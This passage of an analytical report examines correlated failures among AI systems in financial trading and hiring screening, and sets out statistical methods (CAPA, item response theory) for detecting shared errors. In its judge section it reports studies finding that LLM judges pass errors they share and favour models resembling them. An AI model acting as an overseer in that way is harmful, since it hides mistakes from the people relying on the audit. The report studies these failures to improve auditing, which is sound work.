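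None of these experiments tests whether AI traders would defer to one another more in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models what would happen if they did. In the simplest case, each agent has its own rate of harmful actions, b, and adds a fraction d of the average rate among its peers, which raises the rate to b / (1 − d). An increase in d from 0.2 to 0.6 would then double the rate of harmful actions, even if b stayed the same. These numbers are illustrative too, and the paper describes calibration to real data as an open problem.

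### Can adoption itself make a market fragile?

In the equations at the start of this section, δ stays the same however many traders use AI. But Meng and Chen (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* that widespread adoption makes the market thinner. In their model, AI traders receive signals that contain a common error, so they tend to buy and sell together. Their trades move the price, and the price affects the true value, as when a falling share price raises a company's borrowing costs. The AI systems then retrain on data that includes the price changes they caused.

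If each round of this feedback adds a fraction r of the one before, the total effect is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1 / (1 − r). Meng and Chen set

r = φhβ / (price impact),

where φ is the share of investors who use AI, h is the weight of the common error in their signals, and β is the fraction of any mispricing that passes into the true value. They estimate φ at about 0.70, h at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. Extreme losses would then be 18–54% larger than without the feedback. (They call h a correlation, but if the common and private errors are equally large, two AI signals have an error correlation of h², or 0.36.)

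In Meng and Chen's model, price impact falls as adoption rises, which makes r grow faster than φ. They describe this as a loss of market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth, so the market becomes deeper when each order moves the price less. With their estimates, and with the common error as variable as the true value, their equation gives a fall in price impact of about 8%.

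Dividing by price impact is also odd. A shared mistake should do more damage when orders move the price further, so price impact should strengthen the feedback. Unless this can be reconciled with the model, the 18–54% figure isn't a reliable estimate. The intuition may still be right, since a market in which most traders want to sell at once has few buyers left, but these equations don't establish it.

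The model's explanation of why firms adopt AI doesn't depend on that formula. A fund manager who departs from the consensus and does badly may be fired, while one who fails along with everyone else probably won't be. Each new adopter therefore increases the pressure on the rest, and adoption can jump suddenly once the pressure passes a threshold. Going back is harder, because people who rely on AI lose the skill to judge for themselves. Firms here may share a system because failing together is safer than failing alone, whereas firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model share a ranking because it is more accurate.

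For evidence, Meng and Chen use the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers disclose their holdings. They compare pairs of portfolios by cosine similarity, which is 0 if two portfolios have no holdings in common and 1 if their proportions are identical. Average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 from late 2016 to 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. In two quarters of 2020, during the pandemic, average similarity reached 0.131.

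Portfolios can become more alike even if managers don't change how they make decisions. Suppose one fund holds equal amounts of shares A and B, and another holds equal amounts of A and C. Their similarity is 0.5. If the price of A doubles, their similarity rises to 0.8, although neither fund has traded. A few very large technology companies grew rapidly over this period, which would have made portfolios more alike in the same way. The researchers chose late 2016 as the dividing line because deep learning was then arriving in asset management, but the comparison across that date doesn't show which managers used it. The comparison also ends in 2022, before trading with LLMs could have mattered much.

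Meng and Chen also compared periods of stress with calm ones. Among managers whose filings mentioned AI, returns were about as spread out in stressful quarters as in calm ones, with a ratio of 1.08. Among the others, the ratio was 1.41. This is consistent with AI users making the same errors in all conditions, but the sample contains few crises, and the ratio of 1.08 is too imprecise to show that nothing changed. Meng and Chen acknowledge that quarterly holdings can test for a slow convergence of portfolios but can't detect herding within a day. A fund could sell along with others at noon and buy everything back by evening without changing the holdings it reports.

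### The Flash Crash and official warnings

Trading programs moved a market together long before LLMs existed. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American markets briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Ross and colleagues attribute this to algorithms with similar rules of thumb. Meng and Chen cite research that found algorithms amplified the crash. This is a weaker claim, since a program can worsen a fall that began for another reason. Hansen and Lee list the crash among episodes driven by human irrationality, alongside the Dutch tulip mania.

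Whatever started the crash, it is a precedent for the loop. A program that sells because the price has fallen pushes the price down further, which gives every similar program a reason to sell. This can happen even if the programs don't understand language or share a base model. The crash is therefore evidence that automated traders can fail together at high speed, but it doesn't show whether LLM traders would be more or less prone to do so.

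More recent episodes are weaker evidence than they may seem. Meng and Chen give two examples of what correlated algorithms can do, the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei index on one day in August 2024 and a 67% jump in Lyft's share price after a typing error. The two studies they cite for this are from 2014 and 2017, so neither study can have examined these events.

Official bodies have mostly described what could go wrong. In December 2025, an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a report on AI. Ross and colleagues cite its concern that firms adopting similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs. According to Hansen and Lee, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could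 make markets more correlated. Meng and Chen report that the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund share this concern. These warnings describe a plausible mechanism, but they aren't evidence that AI has already caused a crash.

Regulators might struggle to recognise such a crash. Anand and colleagues argue that regulators need systematic data on the types of AI that investors use and how those systems learn, because stress tests will otherwise miss the differences between the systems. Without that data, an investigator who saw fifty funds sell in the same minute would find it hard to tell whether they shared a model, had read the same false report or had independently reached the same sensible conclusion.

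## How the same applicants come to be rejected everywhere

When ten employers reject the same applicant, each may have judged that person correctly, or all ten may have relied on one system's mistake. Systemic exclusion is rejection by every selector to which a person applies. It includes both correct and mistaken rejections, whereas the joint failure rate β includes only errors.

### Measuring repeated rejection

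Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the decisions are independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of applicants are rejected everywhere. If the employers share one system, 50% are. When a person applies to k employers with different rejection rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the measure becomes

excess = share of people rejected everywhere − average of (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k),

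where the average runs over the applicants.

A positive excess doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Suppose half the applicants suit the job, and each of three employers rejects 20% of the suited applicants and 80% of the unsuited ones, which is half of all applicants. Even if the employers' errors are independent, 26% of applicants will be rejected by all three, more than twice the baseline of 12.5%. Almost all of them are unsuited, and only 0.4% of applicants are suited but rejected by all three. If the employers instead share one equally accurate system, 50% of applicants are rejected by all three, including suited people who make up 10% of all applicants. Sharing the system therefore roughly doubles the overall exclusion rate but increases wrongful exclusion 25-fold.

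*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measured excess depends on the baseline and on which models and cases the researcher includes. The studies below use the simple baseline of independent decisions, so the excess they measure includes the effect of real differences between people.

Researchers first found an excess of shared failures outside hiring. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three rival commercial products each for text, images and speech. In every setting, the rivals all failed or all succeeded on the same cases more often than they would have if their failures were independent, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). When one product improved, most of the benefit went to people whom the others already handled correctly. Cases that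 are ambiguous or hard for humans explained only part of the pattern.

### Three million applicants and one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) were the first to follow the same people through one vendor's screening at many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, gave them records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

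Applicants to these positions play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applicants aren't recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat them as rejected, because each position gets about 2,400 applications and a recruiter is unlikely to look at those that aren't recommended.

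Most people applied only once, but more than 500,000 applied to several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every position had rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8% and decisions had been independent, about 3% of people would have received no recommendation after four applications and 0.02% after ten. The study's baseline instead uses the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and the observed rate was significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications. The 4% is a rough estimate, since only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions and about 21 of them received no recommendation.

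Some of these rejections came from the same model. The study found 42 models in use at more than one employer, but very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. More often, different models assessed the same game results. Twelve of the games are common to all positions, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so two models that weigh the games similarly will tend to give that person the same outcome.

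To see whether the excess would have disappeared if the employers had judged separately, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the baseline of independent decisions predicted repeated rejection accurately. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be distinctive of centralised screening.

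The comparison is weak evidence because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and those differences can produce an excess without a shared vendor. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of rejection, these chances vary widely across people around an average of about 42% (a beta distribution with parameters 1.25 and 1.75), and every employer decides independently given that person's chance. Then 11% of people who sent four applications would be rejected every time, as would 3% of those who sent ten. These figures are close to the 10% and 4% in the pymetrics data.

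A simulation in the same study shows that rejection also depends on where people apply. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom produced usable results. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. But a recommendation for a warehouse job may be no use to someone who wants to be an analyst, so the researchers also simulated applications to positions drawn at random from those that shared applicants with the ones each person had chosen. People then needed 25 applications before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

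### What the racial disparities count

American regulators look for "adverse impact", where a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all positions, the vendor passed this test, with its models recommending 52.5% of applications from Black applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 58.3% from white applicants. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide disparities at individual positions.

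| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The figures of 25.87% and 14.74% in the paper's abstract are percentages of applications, not people. Of the applications from people who identified as Black, 25.87% (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. Many of those applications succeeded, so the figure isn't a rejection rate. It isn't a rate of systemic exclusion either, because it can include applications from people who got recommendations elsewhere. The extra recommendations in the last row are a better guide to the size of the disparity. They equal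 7.45% of applications from Black applicants and 3.75% of those from Asian applicants.

About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 people did, so it may have missed some adverse impact. Adverse impact can justify an investigation but doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

Data from one vendor can't show whether competition from a second large vendor would have reduced exclusion. An applicant whom pymetrics rejects ten times might pass a rival's video interview or fail it for the same reason. Kim and colleagues' résumé test suggests that switching to another company's language model may not help much, but a game-based test could differ more. The records also don't show whether employers chose pymetrics because their competitors had. They end at the recommendation, so they don't show who was hired.

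### Post-training and older applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) came closer to comparing rivals. They tested language models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral, before and after post-training. These were open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to interview. They built the vacancies and candidates from real labour-market data on 76 occupations. They changed one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age, which gave eight versions of the same person. Each model judged each version 20 times, ten with that version listed first and ten with it listed second. The callback rate is the share of those trials in which the model chose that version.

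Post-training lowered the callback rate of older candidates relative to younger ones by 3.6 percentage points on average. This relative rate fell in eight of the ten models, most of all in IBM's Granite 4, which went from no age penalty to one of 10 points. It rose slightly in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. Changes by race and gender were smaller, favoured Black and female candidates, and came largely from a few models.

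The models also agreed more after post-training. To measure agreement on things other than race, gender and age, Bone and colleagues averaged each model's callback rates over the eight versions of a candidate. The correlation between two models' averages rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. Begin and colleagues studied copies of one model, so their work lacked this comparison across developers. However, the comparison measures agreement in decisions, which may be right, rather than in errors.

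Much of the new agreement probably arises because the models became better at judging how well candidates fit the job. How well a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates before post-training and 16.5% after it. The base version of Granite 4 barely responded to skills, which would have kept its agreement with the other models low.

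Bone and colleagues count a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models give them a callback rate below 50%. If each model independently had an even chance of favouring either candidate, this would happen about 1.1% of the time. The observed rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones. Across the eight demographic groups, it ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% after. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones.

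These rates are a poor guide to how many people would be shut out of a real labour market. Every model compared the same two people for the same vacancy, so one of them had to lose, and ten perfect judges would all have rejected the weaker candidate. A real applicant meets different rivals at each employer. The rates also depend on the prompt. When the models instead rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion across the groups rose from 0.4–0.9% before post-training to 47–55% after it. Older candidates fared worse after post-training under both prompts.

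The researchers could examine the separate steps of post-training in one model, Olmo 3. Its penalty for older candidates rose from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. The same step brought the largest improvement in matching candidates to jobs. The result comes from only one model, but it suggests that developers who want to remove the bias should start with the example answers used for fine-tuning.

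### Is it wrong to reject the same person everywhere?

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who also worked on the pymetrics study, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, object to arbitrary decisions made at scale, though they don't think such decisions are wrong in themselves. Someone rejected by one employer for a silly reason can try the next. But when many employers use one algorithm, or several algorithms built on the same data, a silly reason can close off a broad range of opportunities. Treating groups equally doesn't solve this, because a system can have equal error rates for men and women and still misjudge the same individuals repeatedly.

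In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reject monoculture if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to others. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

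Hedden and Raghavan reply that who gets a job matters most. If the number of jobs is fixed, as in Peng and Garg's model, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm hires its top applicant, the runner-up is first in line at the second. They also dispute that an applicant who is screened out never had a chance, comparing the applicant to a team that misses the playoffs but had a chance at the start of the season. They concede that passing the first screen can bring encouragement and interview practice.

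A shared algorithm might still shut out a whole social group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. With a shared ranking, a group is left jobless only if all its members are in the bottom ten. Ninety separate algorithms seem much less likely to all put them there, but they can leave people jobless without ranking them last. Someone who comes second on all 90 lists gets no job if each list has a different person at the top. Hedden and Raghavan show that if we know nothing about the rankings, the risk to any group is the same in both systems. A shared ranking is riskier if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, and safer if none does.

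They give a similar answer to the worry that a shared ranking would leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, so B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. With a shared ranking, a change in who comes last always changes who is left out.

Hedden and Raghavan find the case for diversity stronger when it rests on information. In their hiring simulations, separate estimates beat one equally accurate shared estimate, though an ensemble did slightly better than both. They call another objection to monoculture perhaps the most compelling: it can limit what employers learn over time. If a shared system wrongly gives someone a low score, no firm hires that person and no one discovers the mistake. With separate systems, one firm may hire the person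 and discover a good worker. Diversity also did better in simulations of this learning, as long as the shared system had no more information than each separate one.

### Deserved rejection, shared error and shared bias

The pymetrics data support Creel and Hellman's concern at the screening stage, where the reply about fixed jobs doesn't work. Anyone who scores above 0.5 gets a recommendation, so recommending one person doesn't prevent another from being recommended. Correlated scores can therefore increase the number of people whom every employer screens out. The same is true of some systems that Toups and colleagues studied. For example, a speech recogniser can get better at transcribing an unusual accent without getting worse for other speakers.

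Hedden and Raghavan's reply still holds for the number of jobs filled, since employers with vacancies will presumably hire somebody. But their model assumes that everyone applies to every firm and that the market clears at once. A real applicant rejected by ten employers has also lost months, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research suggesting that long unemployment makes later interviews less likely. Repeated screening errors could therefore do lasting harm to particular people even if total employment stayed the same.

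It is harder to say whether the rejections were arbitrary, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or of how well the scores predict performance at work. Some of the excess must be deserved, because some people are worse suited to the kinds of job they apply for. Some of it is probably shared error. An applicant who plays the games badly because of a headache will carry the results from one employer to the next for up to 330 days. There is no way to tell from the records whether an applicant played badly once or would do so every time.

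We can learn a little more from the language-model experiment, because it isolates the effect of age. If post-trained models had excluded older candidates as rarely as younger ones, the overall exclusion rate would still have been 14.5%, well above the 5.6% for base models. So most of the increase comes from agreement about something other than age. Bone and colleagues attribute it mainly to better judgement of qualifications. That's plausible, but they measured qualifications by how closely the text of a profile matched the vacancy, and ten models could all favour profiles with matching keywords without selecting better workers.

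Shared bias can also harm a group when the selectors' individual mistakes are independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suited younger applicants and 30% of suited older ones. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, all three reject 0.1% of the younger group and 2.7% of the older, so the older group's disadvantage grows from threefold to 27-fold. If they share one system with the same error rates, all three reject 10% of the younger group and 30% of the older. The ratio returns to three, but more than ten times as many suited older applicants are rejected by all three employers. An auditor who compared only the ratios would therefore prefer the shared system.

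About 89% of the positions tested in the pymetrics data showed no adverse impact against Black applicants, so the racial disparities there don't look like one bias repeated at every employer. Most of Bone and colleagues' models slightly favoured Black applicants. Age bias was more consistent, as all ten post-trained models penalised older candidates, by 1 to 13 points.

Researchers cannot divide the excess into deserved rejection, shared error and shared bias without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Employers could find out by hiring a few of them at random. Creel proposes randomness for the applicants' sake, but it would also give both sides of this dispute evidence they lack.

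## How to detect shared errors

Nobody knew which of the rejected applicants in the last section would have done well in the job, so nobody could count the mistakes. To count them, an auditor needs cases with known answers and access to every system. The work then has six steps:

1. Run every system on the same cases.
2. Score the answers against a ground truth that none of the systems helped to produce.
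3. Count the cases on which the systems fail together, and those on which they give the same wrong answer.
4. Work out how much overlap to expect from each system's accuracy alone.
5. Adjust for difficulty, by removing the joint failures that occur because some cases are hard for every system.
6. Repeat the test with a misleading input that all the systems receive.

The test cases should resemble those the systems handle in use, because two models that share errors on exam questions may not share them on loan applications. It also helps to run each system several times, since a system whose answers vary from run to run will seem unlike its rivals even if they tend to make the same errors.

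Ground truth is hardest to obtain for the people whom every system rejects, and their cases matter most for detecting shared errors. Human experts who haven't seen the systems' answers can judge these cases, but when the experts are wrong, accurate systems will appear to share an error.

### Six measures for one pair of systems

Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and get 200 wrong. Both are wrong on 100 of the questions, and on 60 of those they choose the same wrong answer.

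| Measure | A and B | Two independent systems | Can mislead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate (β) | 10% | 4% | Both systems are poor |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 65% | Both systems are accurate |
| Agreement when both err | 60% | 33% | They rarely err together |
| Correlation of right-or-wrong results (ρ) | 0.38 | 0 | Their accuracies differ, or failures are rare |
| Latent correlation | 0.61 | 0 | The assumed scores aren't normally distributed |
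| CAPA | 0.31 | 0 | They are unsure, or wrong in different ways |

Estimating risk requires the joint failure rate, but that rate doesn't show whether two systems are alike, because two poor systems will often fail together by chance. Raw agreement doesn't show this either, because two accurate systems will often be right together by chance. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on at least 90% of questions.

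Agreement when both err, which Kim and colleagues used, avoids this but ignores how often both err.

The correlation between two systems' right-or-wrong results is calculated from every question, but it doesn't reflect which wrong answer each system chose. It also can't reach 1 when the systems differ in accuracy. If one fails on 20% of questions and the other on 5%, the correlation is at most 0.46, even if the weaker system fails every time the stronger one does.

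Latent correlation depends less on accuracy than ρ does. It assumes that each result reflects an unobserved, normally distributed score and that a system fails when its score crosses a threshold. The latent correlation is the correlation between two systems' scores that would produce their observed joint failures. If A and B improved until each failed on only 5% of questions, but their latent correlation stayed at 0.61, ρ would fall from 0.38 to about 0.28. A fall in ρ can therefore occur without systems becoming less alike. If the scores aren't normally distributed, however, estimates of how often rare failures coincide can be badly wrong when they are based on the latent correlation.

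Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to correct for accuracy while also taking account of which wrong answers the systems give and how confident they are:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two systems would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent systems that put the same average probability on the right answers as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. If A and B put all their probability on the answers they chose, observed agreement is 0.76. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or 0.653, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.31.

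CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. If A and B never chose the same wrong answer, their CAPA would be only 0.13, although both would still be wrong on 10% of questions. Counting them this way suits a buyer who uses one system to check the other, since different answers at least reveal a problem. It is less useful for someone who needs one of the two to be right.

CAPA also depends on how confident the systems are. Two identical systems that put 60% on the right option of every two-option question have a CAPA of 0, because answers drawn at random from those probabilities would match no more often than if the systems' errors were independent. If both systems became more certain on some questions than on others, their CAPA could rise without the systems becoming more alike.

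### Capable models and similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, all from early 2025 or before, into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two large sets of questions, the more accurate models had higher CAPA.

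Greater confidence could explain part of this trend, but not all of it, because the trend also appeared when Goel and colleagues ignored the probabilities and counted only the answers chosen. Confidence may matter more for their finding that the trend is steeper among models tuned to follow instructions. They found those models overconfident, and they measured the steeper trend with the version of CAPA that uses probabilities.

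### Why an AI judge can hide the errors it shares

Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge passes wrong answers that it would have given itself. If A marked B's answers, it would pass the 60 wrong answers they share and fail B's 100 right answers to questions that A got wrong. B would score 76%, close to its true 80%, so the total would give little sign that the auditor had missed the 60 shared errors the test was meant to find.

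An AI judge can favor models that resemble it even when another company made them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, with no answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects quality, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges. Controlling for each model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

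These lower figures may still be too high. The control for accuracy used multiple-choice scores, but models from two families, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, did better on written answers than expected from those scores. Five of the nine judges came from these families, so some of the apparent favouritism may be credit for answers that were in fact better. Even so, every judge showed the pattern, including the four from other families.

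*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether judges with different designs make different mistakes. It compares three LLM judges (from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. All five judged the same 5,003 cases, each pairing one text with one criterion, and the paper compares their verdicts with human ones.

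On all seven sets of texts rated on graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters. For essays by language learners, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rao and Callison-Burch then examined 84 errors that one decision model, Jev, had made with the most confidence. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, estimated from how often each judge gave that verdict to other texts with the same criterion and human score. This baseline already accounts for any general harshness the judges share, so that harshness can't explain the gap. The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%.

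Some of Jev's 84 confident errors may not be errors. Several people had scored the texts behind 72 of them, and they disagreed among themselves on 62. The judges also used rubrics written by Rao and Callison-Burch, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions. A convention missing from the rubrics could have caused every judge to make the same error, in which case the cause would be a shared input rather than a shared flaw in the models. But whatever the cause, an auditor who used the LLM judges as ground truth would have recorded almost none of Jev's confident errors. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pair of judge and model against true answers, so people still have to mark a sample.

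### Why independent programs fail on the same cases

Engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary software in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. This works best if the programs fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained why they might not. Some cases are harder than others, so let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given case. Two programs written independently will both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, the joint failure rate is

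β = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose that two programs each have a 1% chance of failing on easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and a 41% chance on hard cases, which make up the other 10%. Each program then fails on 5% of cases on average. Both fail on 0.01% of the easy cases and 16.8% of the hard ones, which is 1.69% overall. If every case were equally hard, both would fail on 0.25%. The correlation ρ between their failures is 0.30 across all cases, although it is 0 within each group.

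The same formula gave the correlation between copies of a single model in Begin and colleagues' market, where the cases were hard for that model in particular. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, the cases are hard for anyone who writes the program.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict, with as many as eight failing on the same case. The students had worked separately, so joint failures can occur without copying. Rival AI developers are less separate than the students were, because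 they share training text, methods and suppliers.

*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to pairs of programs for which different cases are hard. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two programs' chances of failure. Suppose each program still has a 41% chance of failure on a tenth of the cases and 1% on the rest, but the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. They fail together on only 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. Because a case can be hard for one system and easy for another, a buyer can benefit from looking for systems that tend to fail on different cases.

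### How much correlation survives difficulty adjustment

Researchers now disagree about how much of the similarity between AI systems is more than difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* reanalyses the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, and the two papers share an author, Nikhil Garg. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design, in which the chance that system j is right on question i is

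Φ(aᵢsⱼ + dᵢ).

Here sⱼ is the system's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtracted this probability from each result and correlated the differences. When they treated all questions as equally hard, most models looked strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

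*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published briefing, reports a similar drop across 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but after adjusting for difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. Only about 4% of possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to compare, and the data Zinner released are not enough to recompute the result. Some pairs could also be nearly identical even though the median is near zero, like the two Kim and colleagues found on Helm. In a test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained.

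These results don't rule out shared flaws, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will just look hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* demonstrates this with OpenAI's models. When the researchers estimated difficulty from those models alone, the correlations between them almost vanished, but they reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The same happened with 40 random forests (models that each combine many decision trees) trained to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

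A simple way to adjust for difficulty is to subtract the average result on each case, but this distorts the correlation between systems' errors, especially in small groups. With two systems, whenever one is right and the other wrong, subtraction puts one system half a point above the average and the other half a point below. Their adjusted results are always exactly opposite, so the correlation is −1 however alike the systems are. With ten independent systems, subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −0.11. An auditor comparing a few rivals should therefore estimate difficulty from systems outside the group, or from people.

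The answer also depends on what counts as difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* gives every answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a hard item. Kim and colleagues would count the same pattern as a shared error. The paper also proves that for any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden properties of the cases would make the systems look independent. A researcher who keeps adding such properties will eventually explain away all the correlation, whatever caused it.

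Some evidence suggests that hard questions don't fully explain shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models still fell into two clusters after the researchers allowed for a second kind of ability. The clusters seemed to follow the models' developers and families rather than subjects such as mathematics, and the researchers conclude that the leaderboard shows some monoculture. On HELM, they can't tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the test can't detect their dependence.

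Goel and colleagues had made a simpler check, grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty wasn't an important explanation for the trend with capability. But their check averaged over models of all abilities, so it doesn't show whether the trend would persist among equally hard questions.

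Numerical answers can also help detect shared errors, because they show the direction of each error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate 529 quantities, about 350 times each. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and the correlation between their average errors was 0.60–0.69 even after the researchers removed a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. If the questions were merely hard, the estimates would probably scatter in both directions. Shared training text or the way the questions were put together could explain the common direction. The researchers suspected errors in the official answers to 5.5% of the questions, too few to be the main cause.

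The same experiment shows that a model's answers can share an error even when their correlation after adjustment is near zero. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors in its separate answers were practically uncorrelated. Yet averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74–79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question. Averaging did not remove the error that all thirty answers shared, which the adjustment had subtracted before the correlation was measured.

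Risk depends on how often the systems fail together, whatever the cause. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, adjusting for difficulty cuts the correlation from 0.30 to 0, but the two programs still fail together on about 17 of every 1,000 cases. When one fails, the other fails 34% of the time, so anyone relying on it as a backup should use the unadjusted figure.

The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If a scanned loan application is illegible, a second vendor's model won't read it any better, and the lender needs a clearer copy. If only models built on the same base model misread it, a model with a different base should help. One test is to give careful people the cases that every system got wrong. If they answer correctly from the same information, a different kind of system might too.

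### Adding a false input

To learn how systems behave when they all read the same false report, an auditor can plant false documents in some of the test cases, since ordinary questions won't reveal this. The auditor should keep the number of false documents each system receives constant while varying whether the systems receive them on the same cases.

Suppose two systems each fail on 5% of ordinary cases and 50% of cases with a false document, and their failures are independent once the case and document are fixed. Each receives false documents on a tenth of its cases, so each fails on 9.5% overall. Both fail on 0.9% of cases if the auditor assigns the documents to each system separately at random, but on 2.7% if both systems receive them on the same cases. Joint failures triple because the shared documents make the same cases harder for both systems, although neither system has become less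 accurate overall or more like the other.

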